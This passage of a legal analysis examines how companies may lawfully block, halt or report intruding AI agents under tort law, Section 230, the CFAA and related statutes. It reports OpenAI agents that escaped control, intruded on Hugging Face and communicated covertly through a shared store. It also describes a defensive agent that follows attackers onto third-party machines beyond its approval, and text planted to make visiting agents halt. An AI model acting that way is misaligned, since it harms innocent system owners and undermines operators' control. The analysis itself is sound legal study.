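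Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of BrowserBase, a company that runs cloud browsers for AI agents. In the statement quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

Both companies could be partly right. Cloudflare's test is strong evidence that somebody fetched the forbidden pages for Perplexity, and Perplexity's admitted use of BrowserBase is consistent with that. But the test covered only a few sites and does not show who sent the millions of other requests. Cloudflare attributed those requests to Perplexity using a fingerprint based on machine learning and network signals. If BrowserBase's other customers left the same fingerprint, Cloudflare would have blamed Perplexity for their visits too. Perplexity was responsible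 for at most 1.5% of the disguised traffic, according to its own figures.

This uncertainty hardly affects whether the block was legal, because a website that has promised nobody access may refuse traffic from anyone. The accusation was legally riskier, because a company that publicly blames the wrong operator could be sued for defamation.

If a website had attacked Perplexity's servers to stop what was actually crawling by another BrowserBase customer, it would have damaged an innocent company without protecting itself. The website could argue that it reasonably believed the attack was necessary, but customers' sharing of a service such as BrowserBase is an obvious reason to doubt any attribution based on a fingerprint. Hugging Face would have run a similar risk by attacking the Modal customer's machine.

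Perplexity also argued more broadly that a company unable to tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper should not decide which traffic is legitimate (iTnews, *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*). Information Age's *Perplexity accused of stealth crawling websites* reports Perplexity's warning that the same reasoning would make email clients and web browsers suspect. The concern about blocking too much is fair, especially because one filtering company's mistake can affect thousands of sites at once. But a website does not have to classify visitors perfectly before turning some away, and an operator that wants better treatment can make its agents easier to recognise.

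### An impostor using another agent's name

Crawlers usually identify themselves with a user-agent string, a short line of text in each request that anybody can copy. A hostile operator could send abusive traffic under the name of Perplexity's declared crawler and get Perplexity blocked for traffic it didn't send.

Defenders have better evidence than the name an agent gives. They can check whether a request came from a network address that the operator has published. Cloudflare also supports Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under which an operator adds a cryptographic signature to its agents' requests, and says that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already does this. A valid signature shows that the sender had the operator's secret key, but the key may have been stolen, and even the real agent may be harmful. If an agent normally signs its requests, an unsigned request in its name should make a defender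 suspect an impostor.

These checks take a fraction of a second, so a company that skipped them would struggle to show that its mistake was reasonable. It would have a better case if it had run them and still been deceived, though it might have to pay anyway.

In an Idaho case, somebody pretending to be Larry Wiseman asked a towing company to move Wiseman's pickup truck, and a thief stole it after the tow. According to LexPlug's *Wiseman v. Schaffer*, the unauthorised towing was conversion, and the company's good faith was irrelevant. A company that deletes the only copy of an innocent operator's files because an impostor has framed the operator would be in a similar position.

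Good faith may still reduce what the company owes. The Idaho court told the lower court to use the Restatement's test for conversion, and FindLaw lists the defendant's good faith among the factors in that test. An honest mistake that the company quickly corrected might therefore be only a trespass to chattels, and the company would then owe the actual loss rather than the property's full value.

A company that mistakenly disables a harmless agent can use the exception for mistakes the agent's operator caused, but the exception does not apply when an impostor framed the operator. The impostor should bear the loss, but the operator may be able to identify only the company that damaged its files. Making that company pay first gives it a reason to check identities carefully, and it can then try to recover the money from the impostor.

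### The shopkeeper's privilege

Legislatures have sometimes decided that a defender should not bear the risk of a reasonable mistake. For example, shopkeepers who suspected a customer of theft used to have to either let the customer go and probably lose the goods, or stop the customer and face a claim for false imprisonment, for which they could owe damages if the customer had paid.

The shopkeeper's privilege, which many states have codified, lets a shop that reasonably suspects a person of theft detain them long enough to investigate. California requires probable cause and limits the detention to a reasonable time and manner. In Florida, if a customer sets off an anti-theft device at the exit, the alarm itself is reasonable cause for a brief detention, as long as the shop has posted a notice about the device.

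Florida's rule is a useful comparison for AI agents because anti-theft gates also raise false alarms, for example when a cashier forgets to remove a tag. The legislature accepted those errors because the customer loses only a few minutes. By analogy, an unreliable flag could justify holding an agent in a sandbox while staff check it, but not destroying its files.

The shopkeeper's privilege does not apply directly, since it concerns people suspected of stealing from a shop, but its limits are the most useful part of the comparison. A shop may detain a suspect only briefly, on or near its premises, to investigate. It may not follow the suspect home and search the house, which is roughly what a company does when it enters an operator's machine to check whether a flag was correct.

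### Section 230 and mistaken blocking

Section 230(c)(2)(A) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects providers and users of online services from liability when they voluntarily and in good faith restrict access to material that they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Paragraph (B) protects those who give others the technical means to restrict such material.

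The word "consider" makes this rule unusually lenient. Subsection (c)(2) protects a provider based on what the provider itself considered objectionable, even if most people would disagree, whereas a shopkeeper's suspicion has to be reasonable.

In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied the rule to security software. Zango gave people free videos and games if they installed a program that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's software classified the program as adware, a kind of malicious software, and blocked it. Zango said users had agreed to install the program and that Kaspersky's software kept warning them about it even after they chose to ignore the warnings.

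The court held that paragraph (B) protected Kaspersky. The company had given its customers a way to block malicious software, and a dissatisfied customer could buy a different product. The court noted that paragraph (B), unlike paragraph (A), has no express good-faith requirement. It did not decide whether the law implied one, or whether Zango's program was really objectionable, because Zango had raised those points too late.

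Judge Fisher agreed with the result but worried about its possible consequences. He imagined a browser that secretly filtered search results to hide criticism of its maker or pages favourable to its competitors. Users who did not know about the blocking would have no reason to switch browsers.

The Ninth Circuit considered a version of that problem in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019). Enigma and Malwarebytes sold competing security software. In late 2016, Malwarebytes broadened its definition of a potentially unwanted program to include programs that users did not seem to like, and immediately began flagging Enigma's two most popular products. Enigma alleged that the new definition was a pretext for taking its customers. Malwarebytes replied that Enigma's products used deceptive tactics to frighten people into buying them.

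By two votes to one, the court held that section 230 does not protect blocking driven by "anticompetitive animus". It relied on Congress's stated aim of preserving a competitive internet. It rejected Enigma's narrower argument that the statute covers only sexual or violent material, and said that spam, malware and adware could also be objectionable. Judge Rawlinson dissented because the statute contains no exception for competitors. Her reading is closer to the statute's words, but it would also protect the browser in Judge Fisher's example, which hides search results favorable to its maker's competitors.

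The limit is hard to apply. Tushnet (2020), in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, asks whether anticompetitive animus requires something like an antitrust violation, and how to treat a blocking company that has no market power. A company may also have two motives. Amazon, for example, could object to Perplexity's shopping agent because it hides itself and because it competes with Amazon's own products.

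The limit also makes it easier for a lawsuit to survive its first stage, which reduces the value of the protection. Enigma needed only to allege a bad motive for its case to continue. *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma's Lawsuit Without Section 230's Help* (Goldman, 2021) reports that Malwarebytes won on the merits in the trial court after two more years of litigation. In 2023 the appeals court revived most of the case because calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" could be a false statement of fact. Goldman criticizes these rulings in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*. A company that blocks a competitor's agent would be wise to describe what the agent did and avoid calling it malicious.

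### Whether section 230 covers AI agents

*Zango* and *Enigma* concerned programs that people wanted to install on their own computers. A case about security software that blocks an AI agent on a customer's laptop would be closely similar. If the vendor wrongly considers the agent dangerous, paragraph (B) could protect the vendor from the developer's claim, unless the two compete and the developer can plausibly allege a bad motive.

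An agent that sends or uploads something also fits the statute fairly well. Courts have treated unwanted marketing emails as objectionable material, so an email provider could argue the same about an agent's messages, and a software registry could argue it about a package an agent uploaded. If the provider was wrong, paragraph (A) would still protect it if it had acted in good faith.

Subsection (c)(2) fits a website that refuses an agent's requests much less well. The statute protects restricting access to objectionable material, but here the material is the website's own pages, and the website objects to the visitor rather than the pages. A website could argue that the requests are harassing material, which is plausible for a flood of traffic but strained for a shopping agent that opens a few pages. No court appears to have decided whether the subsection covers a website's refusal to serve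 an AI agent. The question matters mainly to websites that have promised access or that knowingly disrupt an operator's contracts, since other websites seldom need the protection.

Section 230 offers even less protection to a company that damages an operator's machine, because crashing a server goes well beyond restricting access to material, even if the server was sending something objectionable. The statute also does not affect federal criminal law, so a company's sincere belief that an agent was objectionable would not make it immune from prosecution under the CFAA.

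## Acting on a computer that belongs to someone else

Liability under computer-crime statutes depends mainly on whether somebody entitled to control the machine agreed to the act. A company may therefore shut down a program on its own server without asking anyone, but if it logs in to a stranger's server without permission and shuts down the same program there, it has probably committed a crime, even if it was trying to stop an attack on itself.

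### What the statutes prohibit

The CFAA protects almost every computer on the internet, including foreign ones whose use affects American commerce. The table lists the offences in Title 18 of the U.S. Code that a defender is most likely to commit, then the two main offences in the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Longest sentence, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
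| CFAA, access | Entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional access | 1 year; 5 years if for commercial gain, to further another crime or tort, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| CFAA, sending a damaging command | Transmitting code or a command that causes unauthorised damage | Intentional damage | 1 year; 10 years for listed harms, such as $5,000 of loss or damage to ten computers |
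| CFAA, damage after entry | Entering without authorisation and causing damage | Intentional access, even if the damage is accidental | 1 year; 5 years if the damage is reckless and causes a listed harm |
| UK, section 1 | Using a computer to try to gain unauthorised access to programs or data | Intent to gain access, knowing that it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| UK, section 3 | An unauthorised act that is meant to impair a computer or risks doing so | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, with intent or recklessness about impairment | 10 years |

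None of these offences requires a bad motive. The CFAA defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so crashing an agent for an hour could count. The British Act also covers temporary impairment. Even a careful rescuer is at risk under the CFAA, because deliberately entering a server without authorisation is an offence if it causes damage and loss, even by accident.

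The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by government agencies, but it has no exception for private victims who defend themselves. If a victim crashed the operator's server, the operator could also sue the victim under the statute, even though its own agent caused the problem.

English law gives less protection to a person defending a computer than to a farmer such as Mark Isted, who shot a neighbour's dog. The honest-belief defence that might have helped him applies to criminal damage, and changing a computer's contents is criminal damage only if it affects the machine physically. Parliament dealt with such changes in the Computer Misuse Act, which has no similar defence.

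### Whether a privilege can survive a statute that does not mention it

Legislatures usually define crimes in general terms and leave courts to apply the ordinary defences. The federal statute on assaulting government officers does not mention self-defence, but courts allow it if the defendant did not know the other person was an officer. English courts have accepted that a driver may break a traffic statute to escape death or serious injury. On this view, Congress did not need to write defence of property into the CFAA.

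A person with a legal privilege probably still acts "without authorization" under the statute. A defender could argue that the law itself has authorised the act, but then Congress would hardly have needed a separate exemption for lawfully authorised police work. Courts have also looked for authorisation from whoever controls the computer.

*Christy v. Hodel* (1988) is a further obstacle. In 1982 Richard Christy shot a grizzly bear in Montana after bears had raided his flock of sheep for weeks, and the government fined him under the Endangered Species Act. The Ninth Circuit upheld the penalty. The Act excuses killing a protected animal to save a person but has no such exception for property, and the court found no constitutional right to kill the bear in defence of sheep. That reasoning supports reading the CFAA's exemption for government agencies as a choice to leave private victims out.

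The comparison is imperfect, because Congress was protecting a rare species from the people most likely to shoot it, whereas it wrote the CFAA to protect computer owners from intruders. Those owners include a victim defending its own computers, but also the innocent owner of the machine that the victim enters.

The argument for a privilege is therefore strongest when a life is in danger and the defender has no other way to save it, although the Supreme Court has left it uncertain whether federal courts can recognise necessity without a statute. The argument is weak for a company protecting ordinary records. Prosecutors might still choose not to bring charges. In 2022 the Justice Department told them not to prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA, but that policy covers people who look for flaws while trying to avoid harm, which does not describe a counterattack well.

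### What the 2015 Act allows

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest American law comes to an express rule on self-defence for computers. Under the U.S. Code, a private entity may operate a "defensive measure" on its own information system, or on another organisation's with that organisation's written consent. The U.S. Code (2020) defines a defensive measure broadly as one that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or weakness. The permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides the CFAA and the wiretapping statutes where they conflict.

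The U.S. Code's *Definitions* exclude from "defensive measure" any measure that destroys, disables, gives unauthorised access to or substantially harms a system the defender does not own, or the information on it, unless someone entitled to consent has consented. The exclusion depends on whose system is harmed, so a program that crashes every visitor's machine is not a defensive measure, even if it runs only on the defender's own server.

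The word "own" could be a problem for companies that rent their servers. The wholesaler in the earlier example wanted to delete a helper program that an agent had copied to the database server the wholesaler rented from a cloud provider. Read literally, the Act would protect a destructive clean-up on that server only if the provider had consented. The provider's contract probably gives that consent, but the wholesaler would be wise to check.

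The Act also does not treat conduct as a threat if it only breaks a consumer service's terms. A shopping agent that stays within its user's account and only ignores a ban on bots would probably fall within this exclusion, so the website would need another legal basis to do more than block it. An agent using a stolen password, by contrast, is plainly a threat.

Permission to use a defensive measure also doesn't include immunity from lawsuits over it. The U.S. Code gives that immunity for monitoring and for sharing information about threats, when a company follows the Act's rules. A company that harmed a customer while defending its own system could argue that the Act allowed the measure, but it might have to do so in a full lawsuit.

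The Act remains in force only through temporary extensions. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes a first extension to 30 January 2026. President Trump signed a second on 3 February, which applied retroactively, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A third runs to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who insists on adding a provision about speech.

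If the Act expires, companies could still block agents, because they never needed the Act to do so. They would lose clear protection for monitoring their networks and warning one another, which matters more when the same agent attacks several companies at once. The rules on entering someone else's server would hardly change, because the Act never permitted entry without consent.

### Attempts to let victims go further

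Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given victims of persistent intrusions a defence to prosecution under the CFAA if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack. VikingCloud's *HR 4988 Scam Farms Act* mentions that the defence would also have covered monitoring the attacker's behaviour. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first and would not have been allowed to destroy other people's data. Anyone they harmed could still have sued them.

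Neither version reached a vote in the House, so there is no official reason for the bill's failure. Critics objected that companies would misidentify attackers, damage innocent people's machines and provoke retaliation. To reduce the risk to innocent people, the bill forbade intrusive access to the machines of intermediaries, the innocent owners whose computers an attacker uses. This made the bill safer but much less useful, and it would not have allowed Hugging Face to enter the Modal customer's machine.

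Later proposals would revive letters of marque, which governments once issued to let private ships capture enemy vessels. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed a bill to use them for computer attacks, but Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reports that Congress took no action on it. Senator Mike Lee introduced a similar bill on 15 July 2026. According to his office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), it would let the president commission private hackers, who would have to post a bond, log their activities and do only what the mission required. In return, nobody could sue them for what their letter authorised.

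The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which President Trump signed on 12 August, directs the government to create a programme in which vetted American companies spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups. The companies act on the government's behalf, and officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing. A company that finds it has hit a computer in the United States must stop and report it. The agencies may also require companies to post a bond of at least $1 million.

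Even these companies may not be safe from lawsuits. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) points out that the CFAA's exemption names government agencies, and that it is unclear whether it covers a private contractor. An American contract also does not protect them from another country's computer-crime laws. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the government had still not settled what protections participants would receive.

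Lee's bill and the memorandum would do little for a company facing an agent like those that OpenAI lost control of. Both are limited to foreign targets, and the memorandum covers only groups that commit crimes. An American laboratory running a careless test does not qualify as a target, and neither does a foreign one that meant no harm. A victim who cannot tell whose agent it is could not show that either scheme applied. The memorandum's approval process would also be too slow for an intrusion that may be over in minutes.

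### The long dispute over striking back

Lawyers debated counterattacks long before AI agents existed. In 2012, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued that the CFAA's concept of authorisation was vague enough to protect a victim who followed its stolen data to the thief's computer. He reasoned that the victim still owned the data and so might have some authority to retrieve it. Orin Kerr replied that the statute protects computers, and that only the people who control a computer can authorise somebody to enter it.

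Kerr's reading is more convincing. If owning data gave a person the right to access any computer that held a copy, a film studio could break into the laptop of anyone it suspected of piracy.

Baker's policy argument is harder to dismiss. The police investigate only a small fraction of intrusions, and many attackers live in countries that will not hand them over. Attackers also make mistakes, so victims could identify more attackers if they could look inside the machines those attackers use. The risk of hitting the wrong person, which is an objection to counterattacks, therefore exists partly because victims are forbidden to look.

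Kerr argued in 2005 that a right to strike back would make attackers disguise themselves more carefully and give them a new way to harm a company. They could route attacks through its computers and wait for the victims to retaliate against it. A defender might discover the trick by looking inside the machine, but by then would already have broken into an innocent company's server.

Interrupting an AI agent often risks affecting computers that belong to innocent people, even when nobody plans it. The lawyers Raghavan, Engelking and Tang explain in *Cyber Offense* (2026) that skilled attackers routinely work through other people's corporate servers, university networks and personal devices. On a cloud service, an attack on one customer's virtual machine may affect the physical computer it runs on, which other customers share.

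In 2012, Jay Kesan and Carol Hayes proposed a compromise that would have allowed counterattacks to reduce the harm from a continuing attack, but not to punish the attacker. A defender who damaged an innocent intermediary's machine would have had to pay for the damage. This rule resembles the one in *Vincent v. Lake Erie* and has the same weakness, because it deters only defenders whom the intermediary can identify.

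Opponents also fear escalation. According to Raghavan and colleagues, when the FBI disrupted Flax Typhoon, a hacking operation based in China, the hackers flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic, then gave up when they realised whom they were attacking. A private company cannot count on attackers backing down. Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that private operations can also interfere with police investigations, because a suspect who notices an intruder may destroy evidence or move.

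The Heritage Foundation's *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration* would let any company use defences that merely annoy an attacker, let only certified firms try to identify attackers on other people's systems, and leave counterattacks to the police or firms working closely with them. This ranking is sensible because an investigator who enters the wrong machine and only looks around usually does less damage than one who disables it. But looking around can still expose private data, and certifying a firm does not make a network address better evidence of who the attacker is.

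### When the operator did not intend the attack

Much of this debate assumes that the attacker chose to attack. If an operator has instead lost control of its agent, several of the arguments change, and most of the changes weaken the case for striking back.

Crashing a criminal's server may deter the criminal by persuading them to choose an easier victim, but an operator that does not know its agent is attacking anyone cannot decide to stop. Fear of counterattacks might make operators more careful before they release agents, but fear of paying damages would do the same without harming bystanders.

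A legitimate operator is also more likely than a criminal to help. OpenAI's staff began ending their test runs once they found the problem, which a criminal gang would have had no reason to do. Warning a host or a suspected operator is therefore more useful against a runaway agent than against a thief, if somebody answers in time. An ordinary company is also less likely to retaliate. If a victim crashes its server, it will probably sue instead, and it can prove its losses more openly than a criminal could.

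Slow public enforcement is the only argument for self-help that becomes stronger when the intruder is an AI agent. Tucker reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. If prosecutors mostly leave accidental intrusions alone, victims will have to rely on civil lawsuits, which are useless while the agent is still deleting records. But slow enforcement is a better argument for an emergency service that can reach operators and hosts quickly than for letting every victim break into other people's machines.

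The lack of intent also removes a possible defence in English law. A person may use reasonable force to prevent a crime, and a defender could argue that this includes sending commands to a computer. But if no person intended or knew about the agent's intrusion, there may be no crime to prevent.

### Text that makes an agent halt

Suppose a company puts a notice on its website that makes any visiting AI agent shut down entirely. This is harder to classify than a notice telling the agent to leave, which does little more than refuse access, or one telling it to erase its operator's disk, which is an attack.

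The August ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* may help the company against a charge of unauthorised access, because the panel distinguished sending instructions from entering a computer. But the offence of sending a damaging command does not require access. The operator would argue that the company had made the operator's program unavailable without permission. The company would answer that the operator had chosen to let its agent act on what it read, and that the operator could restart the agent in a few seconds.

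The company's answer is good if the notice ends only the agent's visit to that site. It is much weaker if the agent was also working for a hundred other customers and the notice was written to stop all that work. The company would have a harder time in Britain, where recklessness about impairing a computer is enough and there is no minimum loss. A company that wants the agent gone can usually avoid these questions by closing the connection.

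Content can also create legal risk if it keeps working after the agent has left. Defenders sometimes plant canary tokens, which are files or links that send an alert when somebody opens them. Raghavan and colleagues think these are lawful on the defender's own network but could violate the CFAA if they keep sending alerts from the intruder's machine. Text that persuades an agent to send back its operator's files would carry a similar risk. Text that asks the agent to name its operator would be less risky because it is closer to an ordinary request for identification.

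### A credential the agent left behind

An intruding agent may leave a password or digital key on the victim's server. The victim may read it, because it is on the victim's own machine, and may cancel it if the victim issued it. Those reasons do not justify using it to log in to somebody else's system. The account may belong to the operator, a cloud customer or another victim of the same agent, none of whom has agreed to the login.

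The access offence in the CFAA closely fits this conduct. The finder would enter deliberately and without authorisation, and would almost certainly see information. The finder could not rely on the agent's permission, because an agent that stole a key had no authority to let others use it. If the key belonged to the operator, the finder might argue that the operator's software had handed it over, but accidentally leaving a key behind does not authorise the person who finds it to use it.

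A finder would have the most sympathetic case if it logged in only to delete its own customers' stolen records before they spread. It would still need a privilege that federal courts might not recognise, and deleting the records would add a second possible offence. It might also delete another victim's data by mistake or destroy evidence of who had copied the records.

Reporting the key to whoever issued it is much safer. OpenAI's staff did this in July with the Hugging Face credentials they had found. If the key qualifies as information about a threat, the 2015 Act may protect the company that passes it on, as long as the Act is still in force and the company follows its rules.

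### Shutting down a rented server

Disabling the server an agent runs on is the most dangerous of the three acts for a defender. At least three parties may have an interest in the machine: the host that owns it, the customer who rents it and the operator whose agent runs on it.

Consent from the right party would remove most of the difficulty. If the Modal customer had agreed in writing to let Hugging Face stop the agents, the 2015 Act could have covered the work as a defensive measure on another organisation's system. But the customer could consent only for the part it controlled, so it could not have authorised Hugging Face to shut down a physical machine it shared with other customers.

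Without consent, the defender would be causing damage on purpose. A few hours of lost business and repair work could easily cost $5,000, which raises the maximum sentence to ten years and allows the server's owner or customer to sue. If the machine is shared, the defender could also be responsible for damage to ten or more computers at once. The defender might not know which country the server is in, and so which other criminal laws apply.

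A jury might well sympathise with a defender who had no other way to stop an agent from wiping a hospital's records. But the defender would need a federal court to recognise a defence that Congress did not write, and would find out whether it did only after taking down the server. Companies can avoid that uncertainty by getting a court order before they take down attackers' infrastructure, though this takes time.

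### When a defender's own agent crosses the line

Companies increasingly use AI agents for defence. Hugging Face's defenders in the July attack included agents as well as staff, according to an OpenAI statement that Perez quotes. A defensive agent can respond as fast as an intruding one, but it can also leave its owner's network without anyone deciding it should.

Raghavan and colleagues give the example of a company's defensive agent that is allowed to take active measures against intruders. An attacker takes over a server inside the company's network, and the agent treats the server as one more system to examine. It follows the attacker's connection out of the network and starts acting on a third party's computer. Staff had approved the measures only for use inside the company.

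The company's best defence to a criminal charge is that it did not intend the access. Kiran Raj doubts that prosecutors could attribute an agent's intentions to OpenAI, and the same doubt applies here. It would be strange if the law excused the company that released the first agent but convicted the one defending itself. The defence is weaker if the company told its agent to pursue intruders wherever they went, or kept it running despite knowing that it had left the network before, because a court could infer from either fact that the company intended the access.

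The privileges of defence of property and necessity fit this case badly because both depend on a reasonable belief that the act was needed, and no person had formed any belief about the third party's computer when the agent entered it. The company could use the agent's logs of what it had detected to show that the threat looked real, but it would still have to explain why it let software decide to enter a stranger's computer. A general policy of letting the agent act outside the company's network would be much harder to justify than a decision by staff who had looked at the evidence.

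The third party would probably have a stronger civil claim for negligence than for an intentional wrong. It would argue that the company should have limited the addresses its agent could reach and required a person's approval for any action outside the network. Raghavan and colleagues expect that liability could fall on the network's operator, the software's developer and the company that deployed the agent. Crowell's *License to Hack* warns that agents used in the new government programme could exceed their approved limits at machine speed, and advises companies to audit the active defences they already use.

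When the defensive agent enters someone else's computer, the owner has the same rights against it as Hugging Face had against OpenAI's agents. The owner sees an unknown program using its system without permission, and may shut it out without checking whether it was meant to help. If the owner also runs a defensive agent, and that agent follows the connection back, the two companies may end up attacking each other without either having chosen to. Both could then attract prosecutors' attention. Perez notes that an executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", and that wording contains no exception for defenders. Either company can end its part in the exchange by switching off its own agent, which requires nobody's permission.

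## Stopping an agent through its host, a court or a coalition

A company that has shut an agent out of its systems may expect the agent to return with a new password, or may know that it still holds the company's data on another machine. If the company is not allowed to access that machine, it needs help from someone who controls the machine or another part of the agent. It can lawfully report the agent to a host, ask a court for an order, or work with other firms that each control a part, but all of these routes depend on other people acting in time.

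### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six places where somebody can halt a running agent.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model provider | Ends new output | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The operator | Cuts the agent off from a tool | The program, which may retry or find another route |
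| The server running the agent's program | The operator or a cloud provider | Shuts the program down | The task, if the program starts again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model provider | Leaves the program's requests unanswered | The program, and any actions it has already requested |
| The processors | A chip maker or regulator | Withholds the hardware | Agents on chips already sold, because export controls cover buying chips, not using them |
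| The power supply | A utility or data centre | Turns the equipment off | Effects on other systems; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

A victim can close its own end of a connection, because its website or database is one of the services the agent is using, but the other services belong to other parties. The cloud provider is usually the easiest of these parties to find, since the agent's requests come from a network address. The model provider is harder to identify, as Hugging Face found in July.

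The July agents also depended on a shared store of software components, which is missing from the list. They were supposed to read the store but not change it, yet they exchanged messages through it. Closing it would have made it harder for them to work together, though each agent could have carried on alone.

Stopping an agent by shutting off its model can affect far more people than the victim intends. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore them until 1 July. If a model provider can trace an attack to one account, it can close that account. Otherwise, it may have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off customers who have done no harm.

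### What a host's contract allows

A host can suspend an agent running on its equipment, but it has promised to provide a service to its customer. Their contract therefore determines when the host may suspend that service and, for the most part, who pays for a mistake.

Suppose a cloud provider hears that a customer's server is attacking a hospital, suspends the server, and then learns that the report was false. If the contract allows suspension only when the customer has broken the rules, the provider is in breach, however convincing the report was. The provider owes the customer nothing for the loss if the contract allows suspension on reasonable suspicion and the provider had good grounds.

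Other terms can matter as much. If the host must give a week's notice before suspending an agent, it cannot use suspension to stop one that is deleting records now. If damages are capped at one month's fees of $500, a customer that loses $80,000 of work to a wrongful suspension would recover less than 1% of its loss.

A victim should write its report with the contract in mind. If the host needs reasonable grounds to act, the report should include times, network addresses and copies of the harmful requests, which the host can compare with its own records. The host can do little with a bare claim that a rogue AI is on its network. The victim should also ask for the mildest measure that would work, such as blocking the server's outgoing traffic instead of deleting the server.

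### False reports and ignored reports

Anyone who wants to harm a competitor can misuse a host's power to suspend an agent on suspicion. A stranger who knowingly sends a false report is trying to disrupt the customer's contract with its host, and must know that the contract exists. The customer may therefore be able to sue the stranger for interference with contract, and perhaps for defamation, even if the host owes the customer nothing. A victim who makes an honest mistake in a report faces much less legal risk, especially if the report describes what the agent did without accusing a named operator.

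Stopping an agent is harder when its host ignores a true report. The contract lets the host suspend its customer but does not oblige it to do so for the victim. No AI rule in force that Perez surveyed covers the servers an agent's program runs on, so the victim would have to persuade a court that general negligence law required the host to act.

The argument for such a duty is that a host that has been warned knows its equipment is causing damage and can easily stop it, while the victim can't lawfully touch the machine. The argument against it is that the host would have to judge a dispute between strangers, possibly within minutes. If it were liable for ignoring true reports but protected by contract when it acted on false ones, it would suspend almost everyone who was accused. Limiting the duty to reports with evidence the host can check would avoid much of this problem.

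Legislatures have created duties of this kind for other harms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, even without a court order. This approach suits images because a platform can usually see what the complaint is about. But a cloud provider may see nothing obviously wrong in encrypted traffic, and 48 hours is far too long when an agent is deleting records.

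### Microsoft's order against Waledac

A victim who can't persuade a host to stop an agent can ask a court to order the host to do so. The closest precedents concern botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. A botnet's victim, like an agent's, often doesn't know who is responsible, and the attacks come from machines whose owners have done nothing wrong.

On 22 February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia over Waledac, a botnet that sent spam. According to ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses*, Judge Leonie Brinkema held a private hearing the same day and issued a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant before it has heard the other side. She ordered VeriSign, which manages web addresses ending in .com, to disable the addresses Microsoft had identified. Microsoft told the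 addresses' owners only afterwards, and they had until 8 March to object.

Defendants normally have a right to notice. But *DNS Abuse*, a set of slides from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, explains that notice would have let these defendants move the botnet and destroy evidence.

*Cracking Down on Botnets* (Cranton, 2010) reports that the one-day hearing followed months of investigation. Microsoft had counted about 651 million attempts by Waledac to send spam to Hotmail accounts in less than three weeks of December 2009. Security companies and several universities helped with the operation.

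The order covered 277 addresses that infected computers used to collect their instructions. Within three days, most of those computers had lost contact with the criminals. Some could still pass instructions directly to one another, and Microsoft used separate technical measures to disrupt that traffic.

The computers remained infected. Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) reports that about 58,000 network addresses were still infected at the end of August. The defendants never appeared in court, although they tried to flood Microsoft's law firm with traffic and threatened one of the researchers. On 27 October, eight months after the first order, the court entered a default judgment and transferred the botnet's domain names to Microsoft.

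The court ordered VeriSign to change its own records, but did not let Microsoft enter anybody's computer. Changing the records achieved more than Microsoft could have by breaking into infected machines one at a time.

### Coreflood and the command to stop

The order against the Coreflood botnet went further, but the applicant was the government. Coreflood recorded what people typed on infected computers, and criminals used the stolen passwords to take money from bank accounts. The government filed a complaint against 13 unnamed defendants on 11 April 2011 (Krebs on Security, 2011). The next day a federal court in Connecticut issued a temporary restraining order, and the government used warrants to seize 29 of the botnet's web addresses and five servers that controlled it.

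Seizing the servers would not have been enough because, as the Department of Justice explained, Coreflood kept collecting passwords when its control servers did not answer. The court therefore allowed the government to run substitute servers, which answered infected computers in the United States with a command to stop the program. A researcher quoted in Dark Reading's *Coreflood Botnet An Attractive Target For Takedown For Many Reasons* said the substitute software could send "nothing but the 'stop' command".

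According to WeLiveSecurity's *Coreflood dries up* (2011), the government undertook to record only the network address, port and time of each contact, and not to look at files on the infected computers. Owners who wanted to keep Coreflood could opt out. The government planned to remove the program only from computers whose owners had consented in writing, and it did not ask the court to authorise the removal because it thought that consent was enough.

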